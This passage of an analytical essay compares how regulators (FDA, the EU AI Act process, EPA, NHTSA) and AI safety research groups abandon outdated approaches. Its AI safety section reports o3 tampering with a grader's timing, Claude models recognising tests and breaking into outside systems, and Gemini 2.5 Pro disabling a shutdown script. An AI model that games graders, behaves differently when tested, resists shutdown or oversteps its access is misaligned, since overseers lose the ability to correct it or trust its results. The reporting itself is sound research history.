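The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had a different problem with AI. It could assess how well a network performed, but its procedures were designed for devices that changed little after approval. A manufacturer generally had to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which gave it a reason not to improve its software with new data. The AI software that the FDA had approved by 2019 was therefore typically "locked", meaning it didn't learn from new data once it was on sale.

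In a discussion paper that April, the FDA proposed letting companies submit a plan for future changes along with the device. In February 2020 it authorised software that helps people take ultrasound images of the heart, along with such a plan. Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve these plans in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices two years later. A plan describes the intended changes, their benefits and risks, and how the company will make and test them. Once the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application.

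Suppose a company sells software that finds strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, as long as each new version finds at least 90% of the strokes in a test set. But the company could keep trying until a poor version passed by luck. If each poor version has a 5% chance of passing, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A good plan therefore limits how often the company can try again, or requires new test data.

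The FDA probably adapted sooner than the aviation committee because it had less to replace. Nobody can deduce from a drug's formula that it works, so the agency already relied heavily on statistical evidence from trials. It could keep that kind of evidence and change only the point at which companies had to submit it. Its solution is limited, however, because a plan covers only changes that the company can describe in advance. If a device relies on another company's language model, the device maker may not know what the next version of the model will do.

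### How the AI Act gained rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems mainly by the risk of their intended use. Software for screening job applicants was high-risk, for example, so its provider would have to meet requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight. This works for a product with one purpose, but a large language model can screen applicants, write code or answer medical questions, and its developer may not know which of these customers will use it for. The proposal had no rules for such models, although OpenAI had introduced GPT-3 in 2020.

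National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, began discussing general-purpose AI in late 2021. They included provisions on it in the position they adopted in December 2022, days after ChatGPT was released. The European Parliament added its own duties for developers in June 2023. That autumn France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on the models, but in December negotiators agreed on a binding chapter. It includes extra duties for the most powerful models, which the AI Act identifies partly by the computing power used to train them.

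Legislators could fix this gap within three years because the Act was still a draft. No company had yet spent money on complying with it, and nobody had to repeal anything. Legislators also kept the Commission's risk categories and added a separate chapter, so supporters of the original approach didn't have to give it up.

### Late standards and later deadlines

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems are broad, so companies need technical standards to know how to meet them. A company gets a "presumption of conformity" if it follows a harmonised standard, which is one that the European Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that a standard is listed only after the Commission has checked that it accurately reflects the law.

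In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to produce the standards by April 2025, but they missed that deadline. The Commission updated its request in June 2025. A presentation published by the Council of the EU gives the new deadline as August 2026, while European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives it as August 2025, which would have allowed only about two months. CEN and CENELEC missed the new deadline whichever date is correct.

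CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary procedure under which a standard can skip its final vote if the public consultation goes well. The committee then deals with any remaining comments in the next version. Companies get a standard sooner, but may have to follow one with known faults. This trade is sensible only if the committee does produce the next version. The Orange Book's managers also knew about faults, and left them uncorrected for years.

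The first standard, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026. It took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard covers a company's quality management system, including its documentation and its control of a product from design onwards. Quality management is probably the part of assurance that machine learning changed least. Standards on harder subjects were still unfinished in October. The one on risk management, for example, had reached public consultation only in May, as the draft of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows.

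The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026, before companies had the standards to follow. In July the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), citing late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Rules for uses such as recruitment moved by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices moved by a year, to 2 August 2028. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that these changes are mostly cosmetic because they delay the rules without fixing what she sees as excessive demands on high-risk systems. People who think the requirements are sound can also object to the delay, because the public has to wait longer for the protection.

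The regulation also gives companies a reason to keep old designs. If a company has lawfully put one unit of a high-risk system on the market before a cut-off date, it can go on selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This spares companies from reassessing products already in use, but a company may also save money by not improving a product. Under a provision similar to the FDA's plans, the Act lets a provider describe future changes to a learning system when it is first assessed. However, this helps only systems that go through the assessment, and the exemption lets older ones avoid it.

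General-purpose models have no harmonised standards. By October 2026 the Commission had not even requested any, and it pointed developers to a voluntary code of practice instead. The Commission can revise a code more easily than a standard, which is useful while the models are changing fast. But following the code doesn't give a developer the presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would.

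## Case history: changes of direction in AI safety research

A standards committee can take years to change course because companies and authorities have to agree on the new text. AI safety research groups can drop a method as soon as their leaders decide to, so their history shows how quickly people abandon an approach when they face few formal obstacles. Most of the groups that have changed direction are non-profits and companies, because government institutes entered the field only in 2023.

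### MIRI's bet on theory

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out the research plan of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit then based in Berkeley. They asked how to make a smarter-than-human AI reliably pursue beneficial goals. They thought such an AI was probably decades away, and nobody had a working design to study. They also thought that tests alone could never justify trusting the AI, because it might behave well in every test and then do something its designers had never imagined. So they looked for theory that would apply to almost any design.

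MIRI took computer chess as its model. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal program that searches every possible sequence of moves. No computer could run it, but it made clear what practical chess programs were meant to approximate. MIRI wanted an equivalent for general intelligence.

One problem it described was that the standard mathematical theory of an ideal learner puts the learner outside the world it studies, as a chess player is outside the board. A real AI runs on a computer inside that world and may be able to interfere with the computer or with its own score. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory of learning that allowed for this.

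In July 2016, MIRI announced in *New paper* (2016) that it would spend about half its research time on a second agenda, on systems that learn from data. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) described that agenda, which included how to avoid bad behaviour when a system's formal objective doesn't quite match what its designers want. In 2017 MIRI started a third line of work, most of it unpublished, to find a way of building AI that did not rely on gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that trains neural networks.

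### What MIRI gave up

Nate Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the 2017 project had "largely failed" by December 2020. He meant that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. They stopped partly because they thought advanced AI might arrive before such slow work could produce anything useful.

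Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others looked for something new. MIRI continued its older theoretical research. That year it published work on how to divide a situation into an agent and its surroundings, and on how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities one has considered.

In 2024 MIRI turned mainly to policy and public outreach. A supporter commenting on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* agreed that researchers were very unlikely to solve the technical problems in time. But the commenter thought MIRI had probably hired its staff for their technical knowledge and their optimism about solving alignment, and that the new work needed different skills.

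Soares and Fallenstein had expected their theory to help whether advanced AI came in ten years or a hundred. The first assumption to fail was that there would be time to finish it. This is weak evidence of lock-in, however, because MIRI changed course only a year after reporting disappointing results in 2019, and its leaders were still pessimistic about most of the alternatives. If they were right, no better approach was available.

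Money may also have made the failure easier to admit. MIRI had just given up its main project and had no replacement, but it still expected to spend between $6 million and $7.5 million in 2021, after spending a little over $7.4 million in 2020. It received about $6.4 million in support in 2020, some 69% of it from one funder, Open Philanthropy. Most of this support came before the announcement, so it doesn't prove that funders reward candour. But an agency that must return its money when it ends a programme would find failure harder to admit.

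### Small worlds for concrete problems

Researchers who expected advanced AI to come from machine learning took a different approach. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, described five problems using the example of a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because going round it is slower (a side effect). It might cheat its performance measure by covering its camera so that it sees no mess (reward hacking). It might try something dangerous while learning, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. It might behave badly in a building unlike the one it trained in. People can't check everything it does, so it has to learn from limited supervision.

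Researchers then built simulated worlds to study these problems. The best known are DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds*, which Leike, Martic and colleagues published in 2017. Each is a small grid with a visible score, which the learning program receives, and a hidden score for what the designers really want. In one, the program earns points for every tomato that looks watered. If it steps on a certain square, all the tomatoes look watered to it, so it can collect full points while they dry out. Standard learning programs did well on the visible score in worlds like this and badly on the hidden one.

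Gridworld experiments needed little compute and gave clear results, but the programs trained in them started out knowing nothing. Much research on side effects therefore looked for a mathematical penalty that would stop a program from breaking a vase even if it didn't know what a vase was. Language models made this work marginal. Users can give them instructions in words, and they learn from their training text that people dislike having their things broken, so it now matters more whether a model acts on what it knows.

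### The return of reward hacking

Reward hacking faded for a while and then came back, probably because training methods changed. Early language models learned mostly by predicting text, which left little opportunity for reward hacking. Developers later added extensive trial-and-error training on tasks that a computer can grade, such as writing programs that pass a set of tests. This training can reward a model for fooling the grader instead of doing the task.

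In June 2025 the evaluation group METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks, but in under 1% of its attempts at a larger set of mostly software tasks. In the first set, o3 could see the scoring code. When asked to make one program faster, o3 found the answer the scoring code had already computed, returned it and tampered with the timing.

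Soares and Fallenstein had warned of this in 2014, and their warning has held up better than their plan to deal with it. They described a 2002 experiment in which a search program, told to design an oscillator, turned the tracks on a circuit board into a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. They also argued that a powerful system built to maximise a score would probably seize control of whatever reported the score.

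Other problems from the grids have returned too. In one grid, a program learned to take a forbidden shortcut only when its supervisor was absent. In 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing alignment tests fell to 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, explains that the model had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal signal that it was being tested, the rate rose to about 8%.

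Another gridworld tested whether a program would let people switch it off. The DeepMind team met a similar problem with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a shutdown script while solving maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about whether finishing the problems took priority over shutting down. Once the instructions said that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. A gridworld program could have shown the same behaviour, but it would have had no written reasoning to examine, and a written instruction could not have corrected it.

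By 2026 these were practical problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic (2026) lists attacks by AI systems on real people and computers, and attempts by AI systems to cover up unauthorized actions. In several of the incidents, Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, and the models discounted signs that they weren't. This looks more like the robot knocking over the vase than like reward hacking, since the models did the task they had been given and damaged other things on the way.

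### How a sparse autoencoder works

Interpretability researchers, who try to find out what happens inside a network, have changed their minds about where to look. Anthropic (2023) decided that individual neurons, the obvious place to look, were the wrong unit because many respond to apparently unrelated things. In one image-recognition network, for example, a single neuron responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

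The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained to recover those patterns. It rebuilds the first network's activations, the numbers that network produces while working, from a long list of patterns called features. Training rewards it for doing this accurately and with few features.

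Suppose two neurons have activations of 3 and 4. The autoencoder could rebuild these exactly from one feature for each neuron, at strengths 3 and 4. It could also learn a single feature with the pattern (0.6, 0.8) and rebuild them exactly at strength 5, because 5 × 0.6 = 3 and 5 × 0.8 = 4. A common design adds a penalty proportional to the total strength, which is 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the autoencoder tends to learn the shared pattern if it comes up often. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and guess which concept it stands for.

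Researchers had no list of the true concepts to check an autoencoder's features against, so they mostly measured how accurately it rebuilt the activations and how few features it needed. Bushnaq warned in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (July 2024) that the usual way of reporting accuracy hid large losses. A language model with one of the best autoencoders inserted usually predicted text only about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

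### Why DeepMind's team cut back

Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders before testing them on a practical task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results in March 2025. The task was to detect harmful requests, including those containing a jailbreak, which is text meant to get round the model's safeguards. They trained detectors on 4,046 requests and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, with jailbreaks the detectors had not seen.

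The rival method was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers set the weights using examples labelled harmful or harmless. Probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector that used one autoencoder feature couldn't even fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on the new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

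Probes also did worse on the autoencoder's rebuilt activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost information they needed. The comparison was slightly unfair to autoencoders, because Smith and colleagues had used one to discover that the harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in brackets. If the researchers had not corrected for this, the probes might have learned to detect the brackets.

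Smith and colleagues did not consider their own result enough reason to change direction, and also relied on negative results from other projects. One of these papers, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), found that simpler methods could match autoencoders on several tasks where autoencoders had looked promising. The two projects shared some researchers, so they were not fully independent. Smith's team cut back on basic autoencoder research and speculated that the field had invested too much in it, but kept the method for exploring unexplained behaviour.

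Later evidence supports that decision. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes a test on artificial data whose true features the researchers knew. Three of four leading designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but found only 7% to 9% of those features. Accuracy in rebuilding activations was therefore a poor guide to whether the features were real.

### Did researchers give up on neurons too early?

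Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks the field should never have turned away from neurons. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) revisits evidence for superposition that he had helped to publish, including a circuit in which information about cars seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. He now reads that circuit as ordinary generalisation and knows of no second published example. According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of MIT Technology Review's reporting, one neuron that responded to cats and cars was detecting a V shape common to both.

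Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in one language model have one main job. (A neuron has two poles because its activation can be positive or negative.) About 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand 2% to 4%. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, and warns that the 90% depends on what counts as a single job.

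Anthropic published related evidence in November. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to a model's output. One neuron responds to both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, a pairing explained by the neuron adding the word "John" in each case. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

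This doesn't make networks easy to understand. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical paper from Goodfire (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reported that removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations it measured raised one model's prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a much larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed about 14,000 neurons for each token (a word or part of one) and the largest about 286,000. If Cammarata's 2% to 4% also held for the largest model, between 5,700 and 11,400 of the neurons it needed for each token would be unexplained.

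Other researchers are more sceptical. *Media Monitor* also reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Goodfire has a commercial interest as well. In November, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed buying the company or working with it.

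Neurons also have to pass the kind of test that autoencoders failed. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. They are therefore useful, especially since they need no extra training, but a simple classifier still has the advantage when labelled data is available.

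The turn away from neurons was probably premature, but only partly avoidable. Researchers in 2023 could have noticed how much the turn depended on one circuit, but they didn't have 2026 models or AI agents that could run experiments on neurons. Some people kept working on neurons. In January 2026, months before Cammarata's essay, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that neurons could describe a model's workings as sparsely as autoencoder features.

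### Should foundational research follow current systems?

Nobody has to report how AI safety researchers divide their time, so it is hard to measure how far the field has moved. The podcast host Robert Wiblin says interpretability grew from a handful of people to hundreds in five years. Several of its largest teams have since moved towards immediate uses, including DeepMind's in 2025. On 3 December 2026 Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team, which had long aimed to understand networks completely, now gave more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

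Lindsey's main reason was that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so researchers may soon miss things they could once read. Anthropic also needs to explain why its models misbehave. These are good reasons, but the timing was awkward because the company's own fellows had just published evidence that a network's parts may be easier to understand than most people thought.

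Critics of this turn believe that the value of the most important research can't be shown in advance. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that the new approach compares methods for studying a model's insides with methods that ignore them and need fewer resources. Work that improves understanding may fail this comparison if it doesn't also improve a score.

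The DeepMind team accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest discoveries and thinks some of the field should do it. But it thinks too many people will choose such work because they enjoy it, and it has seen how easily researchers fool themselves. It therefore recommends looking for signs of progress after two weeks and then deciding deliberately whether to continue. The team also responds to the complaint about understanding by describing a way to test it, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden goal and another tries to discover it. Autoencoders have been useful in this test.

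Much of this disagreement depends on how closely the first dangerous systems will resemble today's. DeepMind's researchers think they will be fairly similar if they arrive soon. The MIRI researchers behind the 2014 agenda wanted theory that would apply either way, but they couldn't tell whether they were getting closer to it. That is a stronger objection to their approach than its lack of attention to current systems, because a project can ignore those systems and still be worth funding if its researchers can say what result would make them stop. March's simulations of exploration and exploitation also suggest keeping some people working on each approach.

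### What publishing failures did

DeepMind decided to cut back on autoencoders about 17 months after Anthropic's October 2023 paper. MIRI's 2017 project lasted almost four years. Outsiders could build autoencoders, test them and publish what went wrong, whereas MIRI kept most of its project private. MIRI's problem was also harder to test, so secrecy may explain only part of the difference.

The best evidence that publication mattered is that Smith and colleagues explicitly relied on other people's negative results. In February 2025, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* noted that surprisingly few such results existed. The researchers behind that paper admitted in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that they had wanted autoencoders to succeed, but promising results kept disappearing once they tried hard to find a good simple method to compare them with.

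The DeepMind team now thinks it lost much of 2024 by improving accuracy scores instead of trying autoencoders on real tasks. Publication could not have helped until someone ran the right test, and a month's work on a real task early that year might have saved more time than any number of papers.

Detailed negative results can also keep a method from being dropped altogether. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that autoencoders did badly at acting on concepts researchers had already chosen, but are much better at discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. Smith and colleagues had themselves reported an example of such a discovery, in the brackets. They also said they would return to the research if they saw an important problem that autoencoders could plausibly solve, or real progress on autoencoders' main faults.

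## Comparisons across many agencies and research funders

Publishing failures seems to have helped AI safety researchers drop weak methods sooner, but finding out which kinds of organisation generally change course quickly requires comparing many agencies, not just a few research groups. Quick reallocation is hard to count directly, because someone would first have to list every occasion when an agency should have switched. Researchers have mostly counted things that leave clearer records, such as how long agencies take to make rules, whether they ever revise them, and how often agencies close.

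### Has American rulemaking seized up?

In 1992 the law professor Thomas McGarity argued that rulemaking in the United States had become so slow and expensive that agencies avoided it, a problem legal scholars call ossification. He and others mainly blamed courts for demanding ever fuller explanations, and thought White House reviews and extra requirements from Congress had made the problem worse. If they are right, ossification directly causes lock-in, because an agency generally needs a new rulemaking to replace an old rule.

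NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, is the best-known example. Mashaw and Harfst's *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* describes how the agency began in 1966 by writing rules, some of which forced carmakers to develop safety features they had not planned. After serious defeats in court, it turned to recalling defective cars, an approach that judges and Congress preferred. By the mid-1980s it had largely stopped writing rules. It resumed around 2000, mostly on orders from Congress, but the new rules largely required technology that carmakers were already installing.

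Mashaw and Harfst see this as adaptation, not failure. NHTSA moved towards methods that courts and politicians would accept, which were not necessarily the ones that saved the most lives. They report that recalls have no demonstrable overall effect on safety, though in some recent years NHTSA has recalled more vehicles than Americans bought new. Waiting for carmakers to adopt a technology first protects the agency from backing one that fails, as it might have done with vehicle-to-vehicle radio. But it also delays safety improvements, and Mashaw and Harfst think that deferring to the industry's timetable on airbags may have led to more deaths.

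One agency's history can't show that the whole government slowed down. Even the claims about NHTSA are disputed. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese told a Senate hearing in 2013 that they did not withstand empirical scrutiny.

Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, looked for a slowdown in a much larger set of rules. They found 2,792 proposals that the Department of the Interior published for public comment between 1950 and 1990, and 2,718 final rules. They chose Interior because its main agencies existed throughout that period, while the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the workplace-safety regulator, OSHA, date only from 1970. Because McGarity and others thought the slowdown began in the mid-1970s, Yackee and Yackee compared proposals made up to 1975 with later ones.

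| | Proposals up to 1975 | Proposals from 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Share that became final rules | Nearly 89% | Nearly 88% |
| Of these, final within 200 days | About 80% | About 40% |
| Of these, final within a year | About 90% | About 65% |

Rulemaking at Interior clearly became slower, but the department still issued over 50% more final rules a year in the later period than in the earlier one (leaving out 1950 to 1954, when it often skipped public comment). McGarity had suggested that an average rule might now take five years, but only 17 of Interior's rules took that long.

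Some of the extra time went into explaining decisions. The National Park Service's final rules grew from an average of 849 words to 4,014. In a typical rule from 1959, the Park Service dismissed the public's comments in one sentence, without saying what they were or whether there had been any. In 1986 it spent nearly 6,000 words summarising and answering comments on a rule about signs and structures in a Washington park. Longer answers make it easier for outsiders to spot a bad decision, though they don't prove that the decisions were better.

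Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, objected that Yackee and Yackee started measuring too late, at the published proposal, because an agency may work on a rule for years before then. Pierce cites a study by Wagner, Barnes and Peters of 90 EPA rules, which took an average of four years before the proposal and only a year and a half after it. For the American headlamp rule, counting from the proposal would also miss more than half of the wait that followed Toyota's petition.

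Pierce also thinks that ossification affects only important, controversial rules, of which the government issues about a hundred a year. An average across all rules can hide delays to these rules. Suppose 95 routine rules take six months each and five important ones take eight years each. The average is ten and a half months, and 95% of the rules finish within a year, even though all the important ones are badly late.

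These are strong objections, but Pierce overreaches when he applies the EPA ratio to Interior and infers that most of its rules took six to eight years. By his own account, most rules are uncontroversial and agencies can issue them quickly. The time EPA takes to write rules on toxic air pollution is a poor guide to how long Interior needs for simpler rules, such as a Park Service rule about signs.

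Other studies found less delay than McGarity's argument implies. Yackee and Yackee's *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010) covered every active federal rule-writing agency from 1983 to 2006 and found that extra procedures might speed rules up, although this effect weakened or reversed for proposals that had been pending a long time. Agencies may prepare rules that face extra procedures more thoroughly before proposing them, in which case Pierce's first objection applies again. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes an analysis of 150 EPA rules in which White House review had almost no association with how long a rule took. The legal scholar William Jordan followed 61 rules that an important appeals court sent back to agencies between 1985 and 1995, and found that the agencies salvaged at least part of what they wanted in all but five cases.

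So agencies do complete ordinary rules, and a defeat in court usually doesn't end a rule. But replacing an obsolete safety test is likely to be one of the controversial cases, because established firms have already paid to meet the old one. Pierce acknowledged that nobody had timed a large sample of important rules from start to finish, and Yackee and Yackee could not count the rules that agencies never proposed because they expected opposition.

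An agency with fewer checks can move faster. Pierce gives the example of a board that Congress created in 1852, when steamboat boilers often exploded. The board could make safety rules and revoke operators' licences, and no federal court could review its decisions. Pierce says that within five years it had taken the steps needed to make explosions less common. The same freedom would let an agency discard a good rule just as quickly, and people harmed by a mistake would have nowhere to appeal.

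### Standards that nobody revisits

The number of new rules an agency issues is a poor measure of how well it maintains its old ones. EPA bases pollution limits for many industries on what available equipment can achieve, and Congress expected it to update these limits as equipment improved. *Emerging Science, Adaptive Regulation, and the Problem of Rulemaking Ruts* (Blais and Wagner, 2008) found that more than 72% of 1,122 standards under the Clean Water Act had never been revised, and that the standards were about 22 years old on average. EPA had also never revised about half of the Clean Air Act standards for new industrial sources.

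Even these figures make the agency's record look better than it is. Blais and Wagner examined 14 revisions to 11 of the Clean Air Act standards and found that 10 were minor or technical, including one that changed "metric ton" to "megagram". None of the other four seemed to result from better pollution-control equipment.

They argue that once a standard exists, its politics change. When EPA first writes a limit, environmental groups push for a strict one and companies may disagree with each other. Years later, the press has lost interest and environmental groups gain little from a lawsuit over an obscure technical update. The companies have all bought equipment to meet the old limit, so they have a common reason to defend it. EPA would face a long fight if it tried to update the limit, and would get little credit for doing so.

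A fixed limit may also discourage anyone from inventing better equipment, because companies have no reason to buy it. This complicates the three-part test for lock-in, which requires that a better approach was available. An agency that never updates its standards may be partly responsible for the lack of an alternative.

Blais and Wagner assumed that pollution-control equipment had improved over thirty years, but they didn't measure whether it had. The assumption is reasonable on average but may be wrong for particular industries. Their numbers are therefore clearer evidence of neglect than of lock-in. They also mention a less excusable case, OSHA's workplace limit for beryllium, a toxic metal. Two scientists reportedly chose the limit during a taxi ride in the 1940s. OSHA adopted it in the early 1970s and still used it in 2008.

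### Reviews with a date and new evidence

Since the 1970s, presidents of both parties have told agencies to re-examine their old rules, with little visible result. In 1992, George H. W. Bush gave every agency 90 days to find unnecessary rules. Murray Weidenbaum, an economist who advised on the effort, later wrote that it was hard to point to specific changes that followed.

In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) examined 32 American programmes for two features: a prior commitment to reconsider a policy from scratch, and an organised effort to gather new evidence for that review. Only five programmes had both. These were EPA's standards for outdoor air, the NTSB's investigations of air accidents, the monitoring of medicines after approval, and two series of expert reviews of nutrition standards, one for people and one for animals.

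For more than half of the 32 programmes, McCray and colleagues either could not confirm that anyone had carried them out or found that they involved no real change to existing rules. Six were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Other programmes changed rules without gathering evidence. NHTSA published a series of studies of how well its safety rules had worked, but the staff whom McCray and colleagues interviewed knew of no case where the agency had used one to adjust a rule.

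The air-quality programme is the most developed of the five. Congress requires EPA to review its limits for six common pollutants every five years, in four steps:

1. **Evidence.** EPA's research staff summarise what scientists know about a pollutant's effects on health.
2. **Outside check.** A committee of independent scientists decides whether the summary is sound and up to date.
3. **Policy.** EPA's policy officials consider whether the evidence justifies a different limit.
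4. **Decision.** The head of EPA keeps the limit or begins to change it.

The reviews adjusted the numbers in EPA's standards and also changed its view of what the problem was and how to measure it. EPA's first standard for particles in the air covered all sizes, because the original worry was visible black smoke. Studies then linked the harm more closely to small particles, so EPA switched to those under 10 micrometres across and later set a limit for those under 2.5. McCray and colleagues cite estimates that controlling these particles accounts for about two-thirds of the benefits of all federal regulation.

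A scheduled review also gives people a reason to do research, because few funders will pay to study a question that an agency has closed for good. Congress spent more on particle research than EPA had requested, and the National Academies, which advise the government on science, helped direct a ten-year programme towards the gaps that mattered for the coming reviews.

EPA often missed the five-year deadline, and it started several reviews only after opponents sued and a court ordered it to. The programme still looks stronger than the review requirements for the industrial standards that Blais and Wagner studied. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to review those standards every eight years, but lets it skip a review that it considers inappropriate. The Clean Water Act calls for revisions of some standards only "from time to time". Blais and Wagner regard these duties as largely unenforceable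 in court. Review deadlines probably do the most good when outsiders can enforce them.

This comparison is an imperfect test, though, because six famous pollutants attract far more attention than hundreds of limits for particular kinds of factory. McCray and colleagues found candidates for their survey by asking around, chose the five programmes for their design, and didn't measure whether such programmes change faster than others. Their survey is good evidence that planned adaptation can work in a large agency, but only weak evidence of how much difference it makes.

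Planned adaptation has drawbacks, which may explain why no agency in the survey had enthusiastically promoted it. Staff who re-examine old rules have less time to write new ones. A company may hesitate to buy equipment for a limit that could change in five years, and inspectors may find it harder to enforce a rule that everyone knows is provisional. McCray and colleagues suspect that firms sometimes prefer a bad rule to a changing one. The reviews also need steady funding. Experts used to update the human nutrition standards about every five years, but after their core funding ended in 1995 they had to find new sponsors for each review.

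### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause puts the burden of argument on people who want to keep a rule, because the rule ends if nobody acts.

The best evidence that sunset provisions have an effect is *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review*, a comparison of all fifty American states published in *Public Finance Review*. It found that sunset provisions reduced the amount of regulation more than other kinds of review did. But a state can reduce regulation by dropping good rules as well as obsolete ones, so this result doesn't show that sunset provisions cure lock-in. States that adopt them may also have already been more inclined to deregulate.

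Renewing rules can take a lot of staff time. If an agency has 200 rules that each expire after ten years, it must review an average of 20 a year. If a proper review takes one person three months, this will keep five people busy full-time. An agency that can spare only one person must either let sound rules lapse or renew most of them without a proper review. Congress's renewal of the EINSTEIN network-monitoring system illustrates the danger of renewal without proper review. Limiting sunset clauses to rules that name a particular technology or test would reduce the work and focus it on the rules most likely to go out of date.

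A sunset clause is also safer if the agency has to gather evidence before the deadline. Otherwise legislators decide the rule's future with no better information than they had when they made it. In a technical field, their decision may depend mostly on which party is in power at the time.

### NHTSA and "vestigial" rules

In January 2026 NHTSA tried a different way of finding obsolete rules, by asking the public to name them. Its notice in the Federal Register (2026) compares some vehicle safety requirements to the appendix or wisdom teeth, which may once have been useful but can now cause harm. It asked for examples of four kinds:

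- requirements for hardware that better technology has replaced
- tests that don't suit new designs, such as cars without a steering wheel
- burdens that produce no measurable gain in safety
- rules that keep out new safety technology by favouring an old one

NHTSA's notice is a rare case of a safety agency describing its own lock-in. The agency wrote that many of its standards suited the technology of the 1970s or 1980s, and that manufacturers sometimes have to design for a test instead of for safety. It asked people to support their suggestions with data.

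Some of the nominees are convincing. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer testing and advocacy group, named a tyre-strength test designed for an older type of tyre. It knew of no evidence from the road that modern radial tyres need the test. It also criticised a 1971 test that exposes car interiors to an open flame. Fewer than 10% of vehicle fires start from open flames or smoking materials, but manufacturers still add flame retardants to pass the test, and some of these chemicals are toxic. In January 2025, Consumer Reports and two other groups asked NHTSA to replace the flame test with a smouldering test. More than a year later, they had received no substantive reply.

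MEMA (2026), which represents vehicle suppliers, likewise argued that the standards' aims remain essential even where individual requirements are outdated. When a consumer group and an industry group agree that some tests are obsolete, industry resistance is unlikely to explain why all of them remain in place.

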